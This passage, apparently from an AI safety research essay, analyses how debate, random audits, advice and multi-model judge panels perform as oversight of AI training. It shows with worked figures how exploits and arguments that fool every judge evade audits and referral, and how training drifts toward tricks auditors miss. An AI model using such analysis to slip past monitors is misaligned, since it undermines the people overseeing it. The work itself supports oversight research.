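All of these figures are for ordinary debates. An attacker who searches against the model submits only arguments that the model accepts, so the model's error rate on them is 100%. The remaining protection is the person's error rate on those selected arguments,

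P(person errs | model errs) = P(both err) / m.

After the search, the joint error is 10% if the errors are independent and 40% if their correlation is 0.5. Both figures are five times what they were before the search, and the model no longer adds to the defence.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate of this conditional rate for ordinary questions. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was wrong on 31.1% of the questions, and on 8.9% of all the questions it was wrong while most people were right. If these figures describe the same questions, people were also wrong on 71% of those the model missed, compared with 50% of all the questions.

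Much of that overlap probably arises because some questions are hard for everyone. Selection by an attacker could raise or lower the rate. A human check would probably stop the meaningless strings that a gradient-guided search can find, but an argument that exploits a bias shared by people and models would get past both. The detective debates suggest that screening on models does not protect people from the arguments that get through.

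### Auditing a sample

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues argued that people should not evaluate each output during training. They expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, while people design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Google DeepMind researchers had earlier expected people to do the judging.

One reason is that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rate of 260 tokens a minute for human labelling, at which a million tokens would take 64 hours. People can't judge every step of training at that pace, so the proposal is hard to avoid for such tasks. Its safety depends on how well the audits work.

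An exploit can escape an audit because nobody picks the debate or because the auditor reads it and notices nothing. Suppose people audit a random 1% of debates, and training produces 300 exploits. The chance of auditing at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

If auditors recognize only 30% of the exploits they see, each exploit has a 0.3% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting at least one falls to

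1 − 0.997³⁰⁰ = 59%.

Getting back to 95% would take about 1,000 exploits, or an audit rate of 3.3%.

This calculation assumes that auditors have an independent 30% chance of recognizing each exploit they see. But training tends to repeat a trick that works. If auditors always recognize 30% of tricks and never recognize the others, the chance of detecting a trick that appears 300 times is only 0.30 × 0.95, or 29%. Auditing every debate would raise it to just 30%, because more audits help when auditors miss a trick by chance, but not when none of them can recognize it.

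Audits are also much better at finding common exploits than rare ones. Once half the responses contain a trick, a run with 256 responses per step produces 300 exploits within three steps. An exploit that occurs only once has a 99.7% chance of being missed, which is a serious problem if a single success could do great harm.

It seems better to use audits to discover that a protocol is failing and then change the protocol, as Kenton and colleagues propose, than to subtract reward whenever an audit finds an exploit. If each exploit earns one point and auditors catch 0.3% of exploits, the penalty has to exceed about 330 points to outweigh the gain on average. The penalty would also fall only on the tricks that auditors recognize, so training would shift towards the others.

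The 30% may be optimistic. In its plans for research on human auditors, UK AISI points out that nearly everything an auditor reads may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If the 300 exploits are spread over 100,000 debates, auditors will read 1,000 debates, and about three of those will contain an exploit. They will recognize about one. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the harmless debates, they will raise about 50 false alarms. UK AISI wants trials of AI tools that help auditors, and wants the trials to cover the risks of those tools, since an auditor who relies on one is in the same position as a person with an adviser.

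### Advice that people follow

People who know a model's answer before they check it may find it hard to judge independently. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments and found no overall benefit from either of the simple forms of help they tried.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, asked GPT-3.5 about it and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answers were correct on exactly three of each person's four. The conversations raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model's direct answers.

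Each of the 192 people had one case in which the model's direct answer was wrong. They reached the wrong answer in 120 of these cases and the right one in 72. In 20 of the 72, GPT-3.5 had argued for the correct answer during the conversation, so the person did not have to overrule it. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may fail against a model that deceives competently or one that is mistaken but consistent.

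Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a debate with one speech per side. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the rest, with no significant overall benefit. But when the model's direct answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. The result is still encouraging for debate, because an attack on the advising model also makes its direct answer wrong.

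For the other experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. In this open consultancy setup, participants read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list was a weak form of help.

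Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Another possibility is that online searches mislead everybody on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To tell these explanations apart, the study would have needed a randomized group that did the same research without seeing the model's answer. A separate group of ten people did work without the answer and was also right 73% of the time. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to show which explanation is correct.

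According to the published version, the null results apply only to these simple protocols and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They are still a reason to compare any protocol with the accuracy people would get by accepting every answer the model gives. A protocol can improve on unaided judgment and still fail this test, as the conversations with GPT-3.5 did.

Advice worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking. A model searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences written by Gemini as accurate or inaccurate, 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common rating. People rated the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority rating was right 71.3% of the time.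 Using people's ratings for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then varied which parts of the model's work on those sentences people saw. Showing them search results and selected quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This implies that people with the evidence were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. When the display also included the model's explanation, rating and confidence, people relied on it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind document, had warned that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

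As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more directive kinds of advice began to do harm. Nobody was trying to mislead the assistant. An argument that misled it could influence which quotations it selected, although a person who sees only quotations still has to draw their own conclusion.

The study by Xu and colleagues also suggests that advice helps mainly when the adviser is right. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and gave people the parts on which the model was unsure. This helped with several kinds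 of question but not with the three sets about deception, perhaps because the parts concerned the content of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

### How many judges are in a panel?

A panel can expose a misleading argument only if some of its members resist it. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

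k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. This is the design effect from the previous section, applied to several judges of one item instead of several readers of one debate.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items in which a judge must say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more similar. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges on such tasks, assuming the people are interchangeable.

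Newer and more accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although the models came from three different companies, together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

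Using models from different companies is a weak precaution against correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also among more accurate models generally. In Kohli's panel, two models from one family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

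Adding a second model may not help catch errors, even if its design is very different. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with the most confidence, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model the figure was 86.5%. Some of these errors may come from noisy labels or from models using the rating scale differently from people, but a second model would still rarely have disagreed.

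### What the person never sees

Shared errors matter most when a person reviews only the items on which models disagree. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. That person would see the other 681 items but none of the 29 errors. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so a typical person might well have caught many of the 29 if shown them.

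Mixing strong and weak models reduces undetected errors but gives the person more work. Suppose two models each err 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, like the three stronger models that Hossain and colleagues tested. The formula for joint errors then implies that both are wrong on 4.8% of items, and that they disagree on 6.5%, which go to the person. The smaller open models in the study erred about 34% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the stronger models. If one of these replaces one of the two strong judges, both judges are wrong on 3.6% of items, but 35% go to the person. Undetected errors fall by a quarter, and the person has more than five times as many items to judge.

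The average correlation can also mislead, because it can fall while majority votes become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that this can happen when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges. Referring disagreements to a person has an advantage over voting here. If a trick fools six of ten judges, the majority is wrong, but the other four still cause a referral. If it fools all ten, the majority is wrong and there is no disagreement to refer.

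A single model that refers cases to a person when it is unsure works in much the same way. The fact-checking model at Google DeepMind was in effect a panel of 50 copies, and an argument that misled it in 45 of 50 runs would not have reached a person. The confidence threshold also has to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. It barely did so for GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. Perfect referral would have added 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy, but referral by confidence added only 0.4.

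These experiments used ordinary items and no attacker. A debater trained against a panel would earn reward most reliably by convincing every member, so training would favour arguments that exploit weaknesses all the models share. The developer can send the person a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well as the disagreements, but the odds of catching a rare exploit are then the same as in any other audit.

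The person also receives the hardest cases. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of clearly different ability, and for 33.2% when all the answers came from the same capable model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted for 25.0% of the latter pairs. The human figure includes disagreement between people, so it doesn't show that each student was less consistent than the model. But the verdict on a disputed case will often depend on which person judges it, and asking several people would make the arrangement safer only to the extent that they make different mistakes.
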